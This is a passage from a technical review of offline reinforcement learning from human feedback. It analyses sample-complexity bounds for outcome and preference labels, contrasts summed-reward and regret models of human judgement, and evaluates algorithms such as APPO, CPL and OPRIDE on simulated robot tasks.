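The proof sets Δ = H/(16√n). With 40 steps and 160,000 trajectories, Δ is 0.00625, and replacing a bad action with a good one raises the probability of the label 40 by only 0.00016. The proof then selects at least exp(H/8) versions of the problem, any two of which have different best actions in at least an eighth of the steps. Identifying the right version takes at least H/8 units of information, but the n labels supply at most H/32. The learner therefore gets a constant share of the steps wrong and loses at least H²/(1024√n). In the example this lower bound is only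 0.004, so the theorem shows how the requirement grows, but not how many trajectories a particular task needs.

Although the upper and lower bounds match "up to logarithmic factors", they still differ by at least a factor of H, and this gap remains open. One of the logarithmic factors hidden in Theorem 1 is log|ℛ|. The hard problem needs at least exp(H/8) candidate rewards, so this factor is at least H/8. Theorem 1 therefore guarantees success on this problem only with order H⁵/ε² trajectories or more.

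The type of label also matters. A label that can only be 0 or H is about as noisy as any label between 0 and H can be. The table gives rough calculations for the same hard problem with other kinds of feedback, assuming small ε and omitting constants. Only the third row corresponds to a theorem.

| Feedback | Trajectories or pairs needed |
|---|---|
| A reward of 0 or 1 at each step | H²/ε² |
| The sum of those rewards | H³/ε² |
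| One label of 0 or H | H⁴/ε² |
| One comparison per pair, γ = 1 | H²/ε² |
| One comparison per pair, γ = 1/H | H⁴/ε² |

The first three rows differ because of noise. The variance is about 1/4 for the reward at one step, H/4 for the sum of H such rewards, and H²/4 for a label of 0 or H. So in this problem, seeing only the sum adds one factor of H, and the extra noise in the label adds another. The H³/ε² lower bound for rewards at every step must come from other problems, since H²/ε² is enough here.

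The fourth row is surprising because Ren and Xie describe preferences as a weaker form of supervision than numerical labels. When two trajectories have nearly equal returns, one extra point of return raises the probability of winning a comparison by about 1/4, but raises the probability that the numerical label is H by only 1/H. With γ = 1 and a long horizon, a comparison between such trajectories is therefore more informative than this numerical label. The last row shows that this advantage disappears if people respond to the average reward per step. Because comparisons can be more informative than these labels, the lower bound in Theorem 2 doesn't automatically apply to preferences, and the paper doesn't prove a separate bound for them.

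### The constants in the preference guarantee

Up to logarithmic factors, the preference guarantee in Theorem 3 of Ren and Xie has the full form

√(1 + 1/α) · [H²√(C_st/n) + √(c · H · C_st/n)].

They describe this as preserving the H² of the numerical case, up to constants that depend on the preference model. But those constants also depend on H, and their growth rate can be worked out from the formulas in the appendix.

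The constant α determines how much the expected log-likelihood falls when an estimated gap is wrong. It is γ²/2 times the smallest slope of the logistic curve:

α = (γ²/2) / (2 + exp(γH) + exp(−γH)).

For γ = 1, 1/α is 2κ. The number of comparisons grows with 1 + 1/α, which is about 11 for H = 1, 300 for H = 5, 44,000 for H = 10 and 970 million for H = 20. The guarantee is therefore exponential in the horizon if returns can range from 0 to H. It is still a clear improvement on a guarantee that grows with κ², which is 485 million for H = 10.

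The constant c is harmless. It controls how far the average log-likelihood in the data can stray from its expected value, and it combines two quantities. One is the largest possible log-odds, γH. The other is the largest ratio between the second moment of a log-likelihood ratio and its mean, which works out to between γH and γH + 2. Together they give

4.7γH ≤ c ≤ 4.7γH + 4,

with 4.7 as a rounded value of 14/3. For γ = 1, the term with c is smaller than the H² term once H is at least 3.

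The bound gets worse when people's sensitivity to return, γ, is too small or too large, because a small γ makes every answer close to a coin flip and a large γ causes saturation. The factor 1 + 1/α is smallest when γH is about 2.4, which means that people would pick the best possible trajectory over the worst about 92% of the time. At that point 1/α is about 4.6H², so for H = 10 the factor is about 460 instead of 44,000. If γ shrinks in proportion to 1/H, the guarantee is polynomial, with order H⁶ · C_st/ε² comparisons. Whether people's sensitivity falls this way as trajectories get longer is an empirical question.

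Part of the exponential factor may be avoidable even for γ = 1. In the proof, the H² term comes from fitting the value functions, which doesn't involve the labels. The factor √(1 + 1/α) multiplies this term only because OPAC gives the Bellman loss and the preference loss the same weight β. The argument also appears to work with two separate weights, in which case the exponential factor would multiply only the term with c, which grows like H rather than H².

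### When every step has to succeed

So far the return has been a sum, and each correct action improves it a little. Some tasks have no partial credit. For example, a single invalid step makes a proof invalid, and a robot fails if it drops the cup at the last step. Ren and Xie model such tasks with step rewards of 0 or 1 and use their product as the outcome.

Theorem 5 proves that such tasks can require on the order of 2^H trajectories despite good step coverage. The correct actions form a password with H binary digits, the recorded actions are random, and the label is 1 only for a recording that contains the whole password. Two possible passwords produce different labels only if one of them occurs among the recordings, and the probability of this is at most n · 2^(1−H). Otherwise all the labels are 0 and the learner has to act the same way in both cases. No policy can succeed more than half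 the time for both passwords, so the expected sub-optimality for at least one of them is at least

(1/4) · (1 − n · 2^(1−H)).

To get below 1/8, a learner needs more than 2^(H−2) trajectories. That is about 260,000 for 20 steps and 280 trillion for 50.

Comparisons can't help here, because anyone who knew the outcomes of both trajectories could simulate a person's choice between them. So n comparisons contain no more information than the outcomes of the same 2n trajectories. This argument doesn't apply to the hard problem of Theorem 2, because a label of 0 or H is a very imprecise measure of the return.

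The difficulty depends heavily on the behaviour policy. If an operator takes the correct action 95% of the time, 36% of 20-step recordings succeed, and a single success reveals the whole password. Scoring recordings by the number of correct steps would also make learning easy, but that could be the wrong goal. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) gives the example of a 100-step process in which each step is correct 99% of the time. On average 99 steps are correct, but the whole process succeeds only 37% of the time.

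Ren and Xie also identify conditions under which outcomes that are not sums can be learned from a polynomial number of trajectories. The outcome must have a recursive form:

outcome from step h = a(r_h) · [outcome from step h + 1] + b(r_h),

where a lies between 0 and 1, and a and b change smoothly with the reward. A sum has a = 1 and b = r_h, and a product has a = r_h and b = 0. This form makes planning possible because the average outcome depends only on the average of what follows. It is not enough for learning, since the password problem has it too. Two further quantities have to be small.

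The reward process coefficient measures how well the outcomes reveal the step rewards. It is the largest value, over pairs of candidate rewards r and r′, of

[sum over h of the average of (r_h − r′_h)²] / [average squared difference between their outcomes],

with both averages taken over the recorded trajectories. For two passwords that differ at every step, the numerator is H and the denominator is 2^(1−H). The coefficient is therefore at least H · 2^(H−1), or about 10 million for 20 steps.

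The Bellman inverse coefficient has the same numerator, but its denominator measures how much the value targets in planning differ between the two rewards. The coefficient equals 1 for a sum but can be large for a product, where the denominator can be small. For example, if the rest of the task succeeds only 1% of the time, changing a step reward from 0 to 1 raises the target by 0.01.

Under these conditions, and with class assumptions like those for sums, Theorem 6 gives a polynomial guarantee for a modified version of OPAC. For outcomes between 0 and 1 and functions a and b with slopes of at most 1, the number of trajectories is of order

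[(reward process coefficient) · H² · C_st + (Bellman inverse coefficient) · H⁴] / ε².

Under the theorem, whether a task is learnable depends on whether these two coefficients are small, which may be hard to check. The reward process coefficient can also be too strict. When the outcome is the sum of the rewards, shifting a constant reward from one step to another leaves every outcome unchanged but makes the coefficient infinite. Theorem 1 covers that case because it depends only on the total, while Theorem 6 would require a class of rewards that excludes such shifts.

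### Other exponential claims

Emadi argues that labels on final outcomes carry exponentially less information about earlier steps. The process passes through a series of abstract states, such as the quality grade of a part in a factory. The difference between a good and a bad starting grade shrinks by a factor η at each stage, because each stage partly mixes the grades. The information about step t is therefore proportional to η^(H−t). The critical horizon is the greatest distance from the outcome at which n labels are still informative. In Emadi's example, with 10,000 test results and a signal strength of 0.2, the critical horizon is 47 steps for η = 0.85 and 72 steps for η = 0.90, so a 50-stage process would need an intermediate check only in the first case.

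This result is compatible with the polynomial bounds because the assumptions differ. When the return is a sum, the reward from step 1 counts fully towards the total however many steps follow. In Emadi's model, an early action affects the outcome only through the states that come after it, and the effect fades. A return with a reward only at the last step is still a sum, so the polynomial results could still apply if step coverage stayed bounded. But Emadi states that coverage in this setting worsens exponentially with the horizon, and that the equivalence proved by Jia and colleagues therefore does not apply.

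An early action that hardly changes the final outcome under the behaviour policy is hard to evaluate, but it is also unimportant for that policy. The missing information matters mainly when a better policy would preserve the action's benefit. For example, if the recorded robot usually drops the cup later anyway, a firm grip has little effect on the outcome, but it could be essential for a robot that handles the remaining steps well.

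For long processes, Emadi recommends intermediate checks. To keep the number of samples polynomial, the number of checks must grow at least in proportion to H/log H. This is nearly as fast as the number of steps, H, so the checks would save little over labelling every step.

*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies learners that collect their own trajectories, and extends its algorithm from numerical outcomes to preferences with the same guarantee. According to Ren and Xie, the paper proves a polynomial bound, of order H³/ε² times a coverage constant for the environment, and an exponential gap between outcome and per-step feedback on some problems. An online learner must discover good behaviour before it can learn from it, whereas the offline bounds assume that the dataset already covers the best policy's steps. The exponential gap is therefore not evidence that offline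 learning from sums needs exponentially many trajectories when step coverage is good.

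## Would comparing single actions be easier, and what do people's judgements measure?

A comparison of two long trajectories reveals little when one is far better, and the algorithm must work out which steps mattered. Comparing two actions in the same state can avoid both problems, but the person then has to foresee where each action leads, so the label measures something other than the reward at that step. Trajectory comparisons may not measure total reward either, because people who watch two videos may not be adding up rewards.

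### Comparing actions by their long-run value

Let Q⋆_h(s, a) be the expected return from step h onwards if the robot takes action a in state s and then follows the best policy. In an action comparison, a person sees one state and two actions, and picks a over a′ with probability

σ(Q⋆_h(s, a) − Q⋆_h(s, a′)).

When H = 1, this model reduces to the bandit model. In the cup example, neither grip earns any reward at step 1, but Q⋆ is 0.92 for the handle and 0.52 for the rim, so the person picks the handle with probability σ(0.4), about 60%.

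These labels make the algorithm's work much easier. The best policy takes the action with the highest Q⋆ in every state, so an algorithm that knows Q⋆ needs no model of the dynamics. Credit assignment is also easier. In the two-step example, comparing L with R at step 1 measures a, and comparing them at step 2 measures b, so the algorithm can tell the two apart, which it couldn't do with the LL–RR dataset.

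Comparing single actions is harder for the person, because the model assumes that people know how well the best policy would do after each action. Someone who expects the robot to fumble after gripping the handle might choose the rim, even if a better policy would succeed with the handle. The labels would then reflect the values of actions under a clumsy policy, and the algorithm would treat those values as Q⋆.

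Zhu and colleagues assume that Q⋆ is linear in known features, so the estimator and its error bound are the same as in the bandit. If the comparisons cover all feature directions well, the greedy policy performs well without pessimism.

### Why pessimism is harder to add

With poor coverage, the bandit method would rate each policy by its lowest plausible value. In an MDP, that value depends on Q^π, the expected return if the robot continues with policy π, but the labels constrain only Q⋆. A policy that grips the handle and then lets go of the cup earns nothing, although its first action has a Q⋆ of 0.92. A lower bound on Q⋆ can therefore be far above the policy's true return. This breaks the bandit proof, which requires that the learned policy's rating never exceed its true value. Zhu and colleagues leave the problem open.

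The performance difference lemma gives two formulas for the sub-optimality J(π⋆) − J(π̂):

- the sum over h of the average of Q⋆_h(s, π⋆) − Q⋆_h(s, π̂) over the states that π̂ visits;
- the sum over h of the average of Q^π̂_h(s, π⋆) − Q^π̂_h(s, π̂) over the states that π⋆ visits.

The labels measure the function in the first formula, but the formula uses it in states that the data may not cover. The second formula uses states that a good dataset should cover, but the labels don't measure its function.

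If the dynamics are known, the first formula suggests a way to avoid this difficulty. For each policy, an algorithm could calculate which states the policy visits and find the largest shortfall that any θ in the ellipsoid allows. It would then choose the policy whose largest shortfall is smallest. The usual argument then seems to require coverage only in the states that π⋆ visits, but for every action in those states. However, finding the worst θ is a non-convex problem.

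### FREEHAND-action

Zhan and colleagues take a different approach. Their algorithm, FREEHAND-action, has no pessimism, and its guarantee instead assumes that close decisions are rare. The dataset contains n comparisons for each step, or nH in total. The algorithm fits the optimal advantage,

A⋆_h(s, a) = Q⋆_h(s, a) − [largest Q⋆_h(s, a′) over all actions a′],

by maximum likelihood, and then takes the action with the highest estimate in each state. The advantage is zero for the best action and negative for a mistake.

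The soft-margin assumption limits how often the best policy faces a close decision. For every action and every x > 0, the probability that the action falls short of the best one by more than 0 but less than x must be at most (x/x₀)^ν. Exact ties don't count, since either choice is then right. A larger ν allows fewer close decisions. If ν is infinite, every suboptimal action falls short of the best one by at least x₀.

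The assumption helps because a greedy policy chooses wrongly only if the estimation error is at least as large as the gap between the actions. Gaps below x are rare by assumption. Where the gap is larger, the error must be at least x, which happens with probability at most the mean squared error divided by x². Balancing the two probabilities gives the guarantee. For returns between 0 and 1, and up to a constant, the sub-optimality is at most

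H · |A| · (κ_A² · C_act · log(H𝒩_A/δ) / (x₀² n))^(ν/(ν+2)),

where |A| is the number of actions and 𝒩_A is the bracketing number of the class of advantage functions. (If each step can earn up to 1, the same argument gives H² instead of H.)

The published theorem contains a further factor, (2/ν)^((ν−2)/(ν+2)), which can't be right. If every mistake loses at least x₀, the assumption holds for every ν. The factor tends to zero as ν grows, so the theorem would imply that a few labels are enough to learn a perfect policy. The balancing step produces a sum of two terms, but the published factor is their product. The sum always lies between 1 and 2, so the constant can absorb it.

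When ν is infinite, the number of comparisons needed to reach error ε grows like 1/ε, more slowly than the usual 1/ε². But even the usual rate requires ν = 2. If small gaps are about as common as slightly larger ones, ν is 1 and the number grows like 1/ε³, so halving the error takes eight times as many comparisons.

The coverage ratio C_act compares errors in estimated advantage differences. Its numerator is the mean squared error when the state and the first action come from the best policy and the second action is random. Its denominator is the mean squared error on the recorded pairs, and C_act is the largest ratio over all steps and candidate functions. Zhan and colleagues bound it by a product of three factors:

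1. how much more often the best policy visits a state than the data do;
2. how much more often it takes an action there than the first recorded action does;
3. 1/|A| divided by the smallest probability of any action being the second one.

If there are four actions and the two being compared are both drawn at random, the last two factors are at most 4 and 1. If the best policy also visits no state more than twice as often as that state appears in the data, C_act is at most 8 for any horizon. Whoever collects the labels can choose which actions to compare, so only the first factor depends on the recorded data.

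The slope constant κ_A depends on the range of advantages. Suppose each of 20 steps offers one action worth 1 and another worth 0, and the choice doesn't affect later states. One mistake lowers the return by 1, so κ_A is about 5, while the slope constant for whole trajectories is about 485 million. This gap disappears when one mistake can ruin the rest of the episode. If dropping the cup at step 1 loses all 20 points, the advantages range as widely as the returns.

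### Learning from what a person does

People also reveal their preferences when they act. Li, Yang and Wang (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, use n trajectories of one person's own behaviour, with no comparisons. Their method relies on the dynamic discrete choice model from econometrics, in which a person takes each action with probability

π_b(a | s) = exp(Q_h(s, a)) / [sum over a′ of exp(Q_h(s, a′))].

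Here the future counts as the person would actually live it, mistakes included:

Q_h(s, a) = r_h(s, a) + ω · E[V_{h+1}(s′)],

where V is the average of Q over the person's own choices. The discount factor ω lies between 0 and 1 and measures foresight. A person with ω = 0 considers only the immediate reward.

The algorithm, DCPPO, works in three stages:

1. Fit Q̂ to the recorded choices by maximum likelihood, and calculate V̂ from it.
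2. Estimate the reward by regressing Q̂_h(s_h, a_h) − ω · V̂_{h+1}(s_{h+1}) on the features of the state and action.
3. Plan backwards from the last step, subtracting a penalty from the value of each poorly covered action.

The second stage makes pessimism possible. Rewards do not depend on the policy, so once the algorithm has estimated them, it can evaluate any policy. It can also add the penalty state by state, because it estimates a reward for each step and not just a total.

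However, choices reveal Q only up to a constant in each state. Li and colleagues fix these constants by assuming that some action has a Q of zero in every state, and state that this doesn't affect the analysis. This is true if ω = 1, because any error the assumption causes in the reward is a form of potential shaping. If the person is short-sighted, the assumption can lead to a worse policy. Suppose the only action at step 2 of the cup task is to put the cup down. A person with ω = 0 picks either grip equally often, because neither earns an immediate reward, and has no choice at step 2. This behaviour doesn't show that an upright cup is worth more than a tilted one. The assumption sets both values to zero, so the learned policy doesn't favour either grip.

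The guarantee requires Q, the reward and the expected next value to be linear in the features, and the data to cover the best policy. The sub-optimality is then of order

(1 + ω) · |A| · d^(3/2) · H² · e^H · √(log(dHn/δ)/n).

The factor e^H arises because people rarely take very bad actions, and comparisons saturate for the same reason. With two actions and ten steps, |A| · e^H multiplies the number of trajectories needed by almost two billion compared with learning from observed rewards. Li and colleagues do not know whether this factor is avoidable.

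### Summed reward or regret?

Learning from trajectory comparisons assumes that people respond to the sum of the rewards they see. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) challenges this assumption, mainly for short segments of trajectories. Suppose a delivery van loses 1 point per step until it reaches its destination. In one segment it drives two steps towards the destination, and in another it drives two steps away. Both segments sum to −2, so the standard model predicts that people are equally likely to choose either, but most would surely pick the first.

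In the rival model, people judge by regret, which measures how far the decisions fall short of the best ones:

regret(τ) = −[A⋆₁(s₁, a₁) + A⋆₂(s₂, a₂) + … ],

P(person picks τ over τ′) = σ(regret(τ′) − regret(τ)).

Each step away from the destination has a regret of 2, one point for the wasted step and one for the step needed to undo it. The first segment has no regret and the second has a regret of 4, so people should pick the first 98% of the time.

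The two models agree if transitions are deterministic and both trajectories run from the same starting state to the end of the episode. Each trajectory's regret is then the best possible return minus its actual return. In such environments, the guarantees for complete trajectories hold under either model.

Random transitions separate them. The table compares a run in which the robot grips the handle with one in which it grips the rim.

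| What happened to the cup | Chance of picking the handle run, summed reward | Chance of picking the handle run, regret |
|---|---|---|
| Upright in both runs | 50% | 60% |
| Upright only in the handle run | 69% | 60% |
| Upright only in the rim run | 31% | 60% |
| Tilted in both runs | 50% | 60% |

A person who judges by regret gives the robot credit for the better grip even when the outcome was unlucky. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, and that training and the wording of the question influence which they judge.

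### The delivery study

To see which model fits people better, Knox and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The workers judged a van moving on a 10 × 10 grid. The van gained 50 points for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep. It lost 1 point per step on white road and 2 per step on brick road. Coins added a point and roadblocks subtracted one.

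The researchers taught the subjects these values as amounts of money and let them drive the van. Each subject then judged 40 to 50 pairs of segments. The researchers removed "can't tell" answers and subjects who had misunderstood the task, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people. Because the researchers had set the rewards, they could calculate what each model predicted for every pair.

| Model | Average loss on held-out answers |
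|---|---|
| Always predicts 50% | 0.69 |
| Summed reward | 0.62 |
| Regret | 0.57 |

The loss is the average negative log-likelihood, so lower is better. At these values, the regret model typically gave the actual answer a probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for the summed-reward model, so neither model predicts individual answers well.

A second, more direct test looked at pairs with the same difference in summed reward. People tended to prefer the segment that improved the van's position more, with rank correlations of at least 0.3. Summed reward can't explain this preference, because it doesn't account for where a segment starts and ends.

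The researchers also learned rewards from the answers and used those rewards for planning. When they split the data into ten or fewer training sets, each with at least about 180 answers, both models always led to nearly optimal policies. With 18 to 91 answers per set, the regret model did so more often. The researchers had collected a second batch of pairs solely to improve the summed-reward model's results, and without that batch its policy was worse than driving at random.

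This is good evidence against the summed-reward model for short segments. We can learn little from it about complete trajectories with a shared start, because the two models make the same predictions for those in this deterministic task. We also can't learn whether people make allowances for bad luck, since the van's moves involved no chance.

### What the regret model means for the guarantees

If people judge by regret, a method that assumes summed reward will fit the optimal advantage and treat it as the reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the consequences of this mistake. For episodes of fixed length, it can be harmless. The performance difference lemma gives

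average of A⋆₁(s₁, a₁) + … + A⋆_H(s_H, a_H) over the trajectories of π = J(π) − J(π⋆).

Replacing the reward by the advantage therefore lowers every policy's expected return by the same amount, J(π⋆), so it doesn't change any policy's sub-optimality. In the cup example, the handle grip has an advantage of 0 and the rim grip has an advantage of −0.4, which matches the difference between the policies' returns. Regret is also a sum over steps, so the arguments for step coverage still apply.

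But the guarantees now require the reward class to contain the advantage function, which can be much more complicated than the reward. Suppose the only feature records whether the cup ends up upright, and every pair compares a handle run with a rim run. Under the regret model, the MLE's estimated reward for an upright cup is about 0.34 higher than for a tilted one, although the true difference is 0.8. The estimated benefit of the handle grip is then 0.17 instead of 0.4. More labels don't correct this, because no weight on that feature can reproduce people's choices.

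The slope constant changes too. In a random environment, a robot can make several serious mistakes and be lucky each time, so its total regret can exceed H even if its return can't. Saturation could then be worse than under summed reward.

Regret has an advantage when episodes can end early. If people compare equally long segments by summed reward, adding a constant to every step's reward doesn't change their labels. The labels therefore can't distinguish the van's reward of −1 per step from +1, which would make it best to keep driving and never deliver. Under the regret model, the labels differ between the two cases, because with +1, driving towards the destination would be a mistake. Knox and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons of all segments of a given length, regret-based labels always determine which policies are optimal, even if people never make errors. Segments with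 zero regret contain only optimal actions, and they win every comparison with other segments.

### Learning a policy without a reward

The regret model also allows an algorithm to skip the reward. Hejna, Rafailov, Sikchi and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, use the principle of maximum entropy, which gives a policy a bonus for keeping its choices random. If w is the weight of this bonus, the best policy satisfies

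π⋆(a | s) = exp(A⋆(s, a)/w), so that A⋆(s, a) = w · log π⋆(a | s),

where A⋆ now includes the bonus. Substituting this into the regret model gives

P(person picks τ over τ′) = σ(w · [sum of log π(a_h | s_h) along τ − the same sum along τ′]).

Contrastive preference learning (CPL) looks for the policy that makes the recorded labels most probable under this formula. It needs no transition model, value function or planning. If people prefer the handle run to the rim run 60% of the time, CPL learns to grip the handle 60% of the time when w = 1 and 98% of the time when w = 0.1.

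The formula doesn't remove the need for coverage. In the LL–RR dataset, the labels determine only the sum of the log-odds of choosing L at the two steps, so the basic objective doesn't specify whether the policy should favour L at step 1, step 2 or both.

CPL can also fail if people judge by summed reward. With one-step segments, it would learn to choose the action with the highest immediate reward, so it would not favor either grip.

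Complete trajectories don't always solve this. Suppose a safe action always returns 5, while a risky one returns 20 with probability 40% and 0 otherwise. The risky action is better on average, since its expected return is 8. But a person who judges by outcomes almost always picks the safe run when the gamble fails, and so picks it in about 60% of pairs. Because CPL assumes that preferred runs contain better decisions, it would favour the safe action no matter how many labels it had.

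## What happens when the theory is turned into working algorithms?

The guarantees for pessimism assume that an algorithm can search through every reward function that fits the labels, which is rarely possible when the reward is a neural network. Working algorithms therefore replace this set, called the confidence set, with something easier to compute. They sometimes learn good policies from very few labels in tests on simulated robots, although part of that success is largely unrelated to the labels.

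### Substitutes for the confidence set

One substitute is an ensemble of reward networks trained on the same comparisons, each with different random initial weights or a different random resample of the labels. The networks' predictions should be similar where the labels determine the reward and differ elsewhere, so their spread replaces the width of the ellipsoid.

The two-step example shows how this can fail. Suppose the dataset contains only comparisons of LL with RR, and each member of the ensemble fits a and b by gradient descent. The feature difference is always (1, 1), so every update changes a and b by the same amount, and a − b keeps its starting value. If all members start at zero, they all end with a = b and agree completely on a − b, even though the labels contain no information about it. If they start from random values, they disagree, but the size of the disagreement depends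 on the starting values, not the data. Resampling doesn't help, because every resample contains the same kind of pair. Neural networks are more complicated but carry the same risk.

Another substitute is APPO's adversarially trained reward, which makes the current policy look as bad as possible while staying close to the MLE. The version that Kang and Oh ran differs from the one in their theorem. It has no transition model and uses the recorded next state instead of an average over possible next states, an approximation that is accurate only if transitions are nearly deterministic. It also updates the networks in small gradient steps, whereas the theorem assumes that the algorithm finds the best value function in every round.

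A third option is to penalize poorly supported parts of the data directly. *OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trains several value functions and finds the recorded steps on which their estimates vary most. For these steps, it lowers the discount factor, the number that multiplies future value. Suppose a step earns 1 and leads to a state worth 50. The step's value is 1 + 0.99 · 50 = 50.5 with a discount factor of 0.99, but only 1 + 0.7 · 50 = 36 with a discount factor of 0.7.

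This is pessimistic only when future values are positive. If the next state has a value of −50, the same change raises the value of the step from −48.5 to −34. The labels don't determine which case applies, because adding a constant to the reward at every step leaves comparisons of equally long segments unchanged. The penalty therefore depends on the reward network's zero point.

### APPO on simulated robot tasks

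Kang and Oh tested APPO on eight tasks from Meta-World, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks such as opening a drawer. The recordings came from learning agents that succeeded about half the time. A program labeled randomly chosen pairs of 25-step segments by comparing their total true reward. It marked the segment with the higher total as better if the totals differed by more than 12.5 and otherwise declared a tie.

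The table gives success rates in percent with 500 labels, averaged over five runs. The "plain reward model" is a reward network followed by implicit Q-learning (IQL), a standard offline algorithm that learns values only from recorded actions. The Preference Transformer uses a larger network that can use the whole segment. The "true reward" column gives IQL's success rate when it is trained on the real rewards.

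| Task | True reward | Plain reward model | Preference Transformer | APPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button press | 88 | 10 | 23 | 54 |
| Button press with wall | 56 | 0 | 1 | 64 |
| Box close | 93 | 29 | 0 | 18 |
| Dial turn | 75 | 61 | 69 | 81 |
| Drawer open | 100 | 98 | 89 | 88 |
| Lever pull | 98 | 79 | 82 | 76 |
| Sweep | 98 | 87 | 43 | 27 |
| Sweep into | 79 | 28 | 21 | 24 |
| Average | 86 | 49 | 41 | 54 |

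Two methods that learn without a separate reward network did worse. Inverse preference learning averaged 24% and direct preference-based policy optimization 15%.

APPO has the highest average of the methods that learn from labels, but it beat the plain reward model in only 8 of 16 cases (eight tasks, each with 500 and 1,000 labels). Its lead comes mainly from the two button tasks, and it does far worse on the sweep task. Kang and Oh reasonably describe its performance as comparable to that of existing methods.

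The comparison can't show whether pessimism about the reward is responsible for the wins, because APPO differs from the plain reward model both in how it treats the reward and in how it learns the policy. On two tasks, APPO beat IQL trained on the true reward. A better reward estimate can't explain that, so the policy learner must have contributed.

A more direct test varied the weight on the adversarial term. APPO learned over a wide range of weights, and a well-chosen weight improved performance and stability. This suggests that the amount of pessimism matters, but the weight used in the main experiments doesn't come from the theory. In the theorem, the penalty weight λ must exceed the trajectory coverage of the best policy. The experiments use a weight of 0.03 on the adversarial term, which is averaged over steps. If we treat a 25-step segment as an episode, this corresponds to a λ of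 25/0.03, or about 830. Trajectory coverage stays below 830 only if the best policy's actions are, on average, at most about 1.3 times as likely as in the data, and nobody measured whether that holds.

Doubling the number of labels from 500 to 1,000 made little difference. APPO's average success rate rose from 54% to 56%, and the plain reward model's rose from 49% to 51%. If a shortage of labels caused most of APPO's 32-point gap to the true reward, and the error shrank like 1/√n with n labels, the gap should have fallen to about 23 points, but it fell only to 30. Most of the gap therefore probably has other causes, such as the shape of the reward network or the difficulty of training the policy.

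### Which pairs are worth labelling?

Kang and Oh chose their pairs at random, but when labels are expensive and recordings are plentiful, choosing pairs carefully can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. The recordings stay fixed, but the learner can use earlier answers to choose which pair to ask about next.

The ellipsoid suggests a simple rule, which is to label the pair whose feature difference x has the largest norm

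‖x‖_{(Σ+λI)⁻¹}.

In the two-step example, suppose all labels so far compare LL with RR, and λ = 0.01. The norm is about 1 for another LL–RR pair, 7.1 for a pair that differs at only one step, and 14.1 for an LR–RL pair. The rule therefore picks LR–RL, which measures a − b, a quantity the existing labels don't determine. Once LL–RR and LR–RL pairs are equally common in the data, both have a norm of about 1.4.

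With neural networks, disagreement within an ensemble can replace the norm. Shin, Dragan and Brown took this approach in 2023 with OPRL, which they presented alongside an early benchmark for offline learning from preferences. According to Yang and colleagues, OPRL collects preferences on pairs where its reward networks disagree.

Yang and colleagues object that such questions can waste labels. The networks' predictions may differ sharply on whether it is worse to drop a cup on the table or on the floor, but a good robot does neither. Asking a person to compare the two would improve the reward estimate without improving the policy.

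Their algorithm, OPRIDE, therefore looks at disagreement about values. It works as follows:

1. Train several reward networks on the labels collected so far.
2. Use IQL to train a value function for each reward network.
3. Find the pair of recorded segments τ and τ′, and the two value functions V_i and V_j, for which |[V_i(τ) − V_j(τ)] − [V_i(τ′) − V_j(τ′)]| is largest.
4. Ask a person to compare τ and τ′, add the answer to the dataset, and repeat until the label budget runs out.
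5. Score all recordings with the average of the reward networks, lower the discount factor where the value estimates vary most, and train the final policy with IQL.

The value of a state is calculated as if the robot acts well from then on. So if all the networks rate dropping the cup as a mistake, differences in how bad they rate it have little effect on the value of the states before the drop.

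To see how step 3 works, suppose one ensemble member estimates (a, b) as (0.6, −0.2) and another as (−0.2, 0.6), and let the value of a trajectory be its return. Under both estimates, LL is 0.4 better than RR, so that pair scores 0. LR is 0.8 better than RL under the first estimate and 0.8 worse under the second, so that pair scores 1.6, the highest possible score here. OPRIDE therefore chooses the same pair as the ellipsoid rule.

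### What OPRIDE's theorem covers

OPRIDE's guarantee applies to a different version of the algorithm. This version keeps a confidence set of rewards and finds a pessimistic best policy for each reward in it. From these candidates, it picks the two policies whose difference in value varies most across the set, runs both, and asks a person to compare the resulting trajectories. After K labels, it returns the average of all the policies it picked. With N unlabelled recordings, the expected sub-optimality is at most a constant times

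√(C_B · log(N|𝒬||Π|)/N)/(1 − γ) + √(κ · d_E · log(K|ℛ|)/(K(1 − γ))).

γ is the discount factor, so 1/(1 − γ) serves as the horizon. |𝒬|, |Π| and |ℛ| are the numbers of candidate value functions, policies and return differences. The coverage coefficient C_B is never larger than the step coverage of the best policy. The Eluder dimension d_E measures how many comparisons a learner can fail to predict after seeing all the earlier ones. For a linear reward, it is roughly the number of features.

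The first term depends only on unlabelled recordings and the second only on labels, so a large dataset can compensate for having few labels on everything except the reward itself. The published κ should probably be κ², because the proof converts squared errors in choice probabilities into squared errors in return, and converting the unsquared errors introduces a factor of κ.

The guarantee doesn't explain why OPRIDE works with ten labels. For 50-step segments with step rewards between 0 and 1, κ is about 5 × 10²¹, so the bound is far too large to be useful. The working algorithm also chooses among all recorded segments, whereas the theorem restricts the choice to policies that might be optimal.

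The paper has a second theorem for when all compared trajectories come from the dataset. It adds a term that depends on how much more often the best policy visits a state than the data do. This term can't be enough without a further condition. In the LL–RR dataset there is one state at each step, so the ratio is 1 for every policy, and the theorem would guarantee a nearly optimal policy even though no number of labels can make those recordings sufficient. The paper omits the proof of the extra term. The first theorem avoids the problem because its algorithm can run LR and RL itself.

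### Ten labels in practice

Yang and colleagues gave each method ten labels per task from a simulated judge, with segments of 50 steps. Scores are returns normalized so that 100 roughly matches a reference expert. Over the 24 Meta-World tasks, OPRIDE averaged 61. Information directed reward learning (IDRL), which chooses pairs using an approximate probability distribution over rewards, averaged 53. The Preference Transformer averaged 36 and OPRL 33. OPRIDE was best or tied for best on 19 tasks. Its lead was smaller on six maze-navigation tasks, where it averaged 57 and IDRL 53.

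Ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 1,024 cases, so they can't determine the weights of a neural network. Most of the information in the policy must come from the recordings and the learning algorithm.

The researchers also removed parts of OPRIDE to see which ones matter. The table shows average scores on seven Meta-World tasks.

| Choice of pairs | Treatment of uncertainty | Average score |
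|---|---|---|
| Random | None | 46 |
| Random | Lower rewards | 47 |
| Random | Lower discount factor | 58 |
| Disagreement about rewards | Lower discount factor | 57 |
| Disagreement about values | Lower discount factor | 83 |

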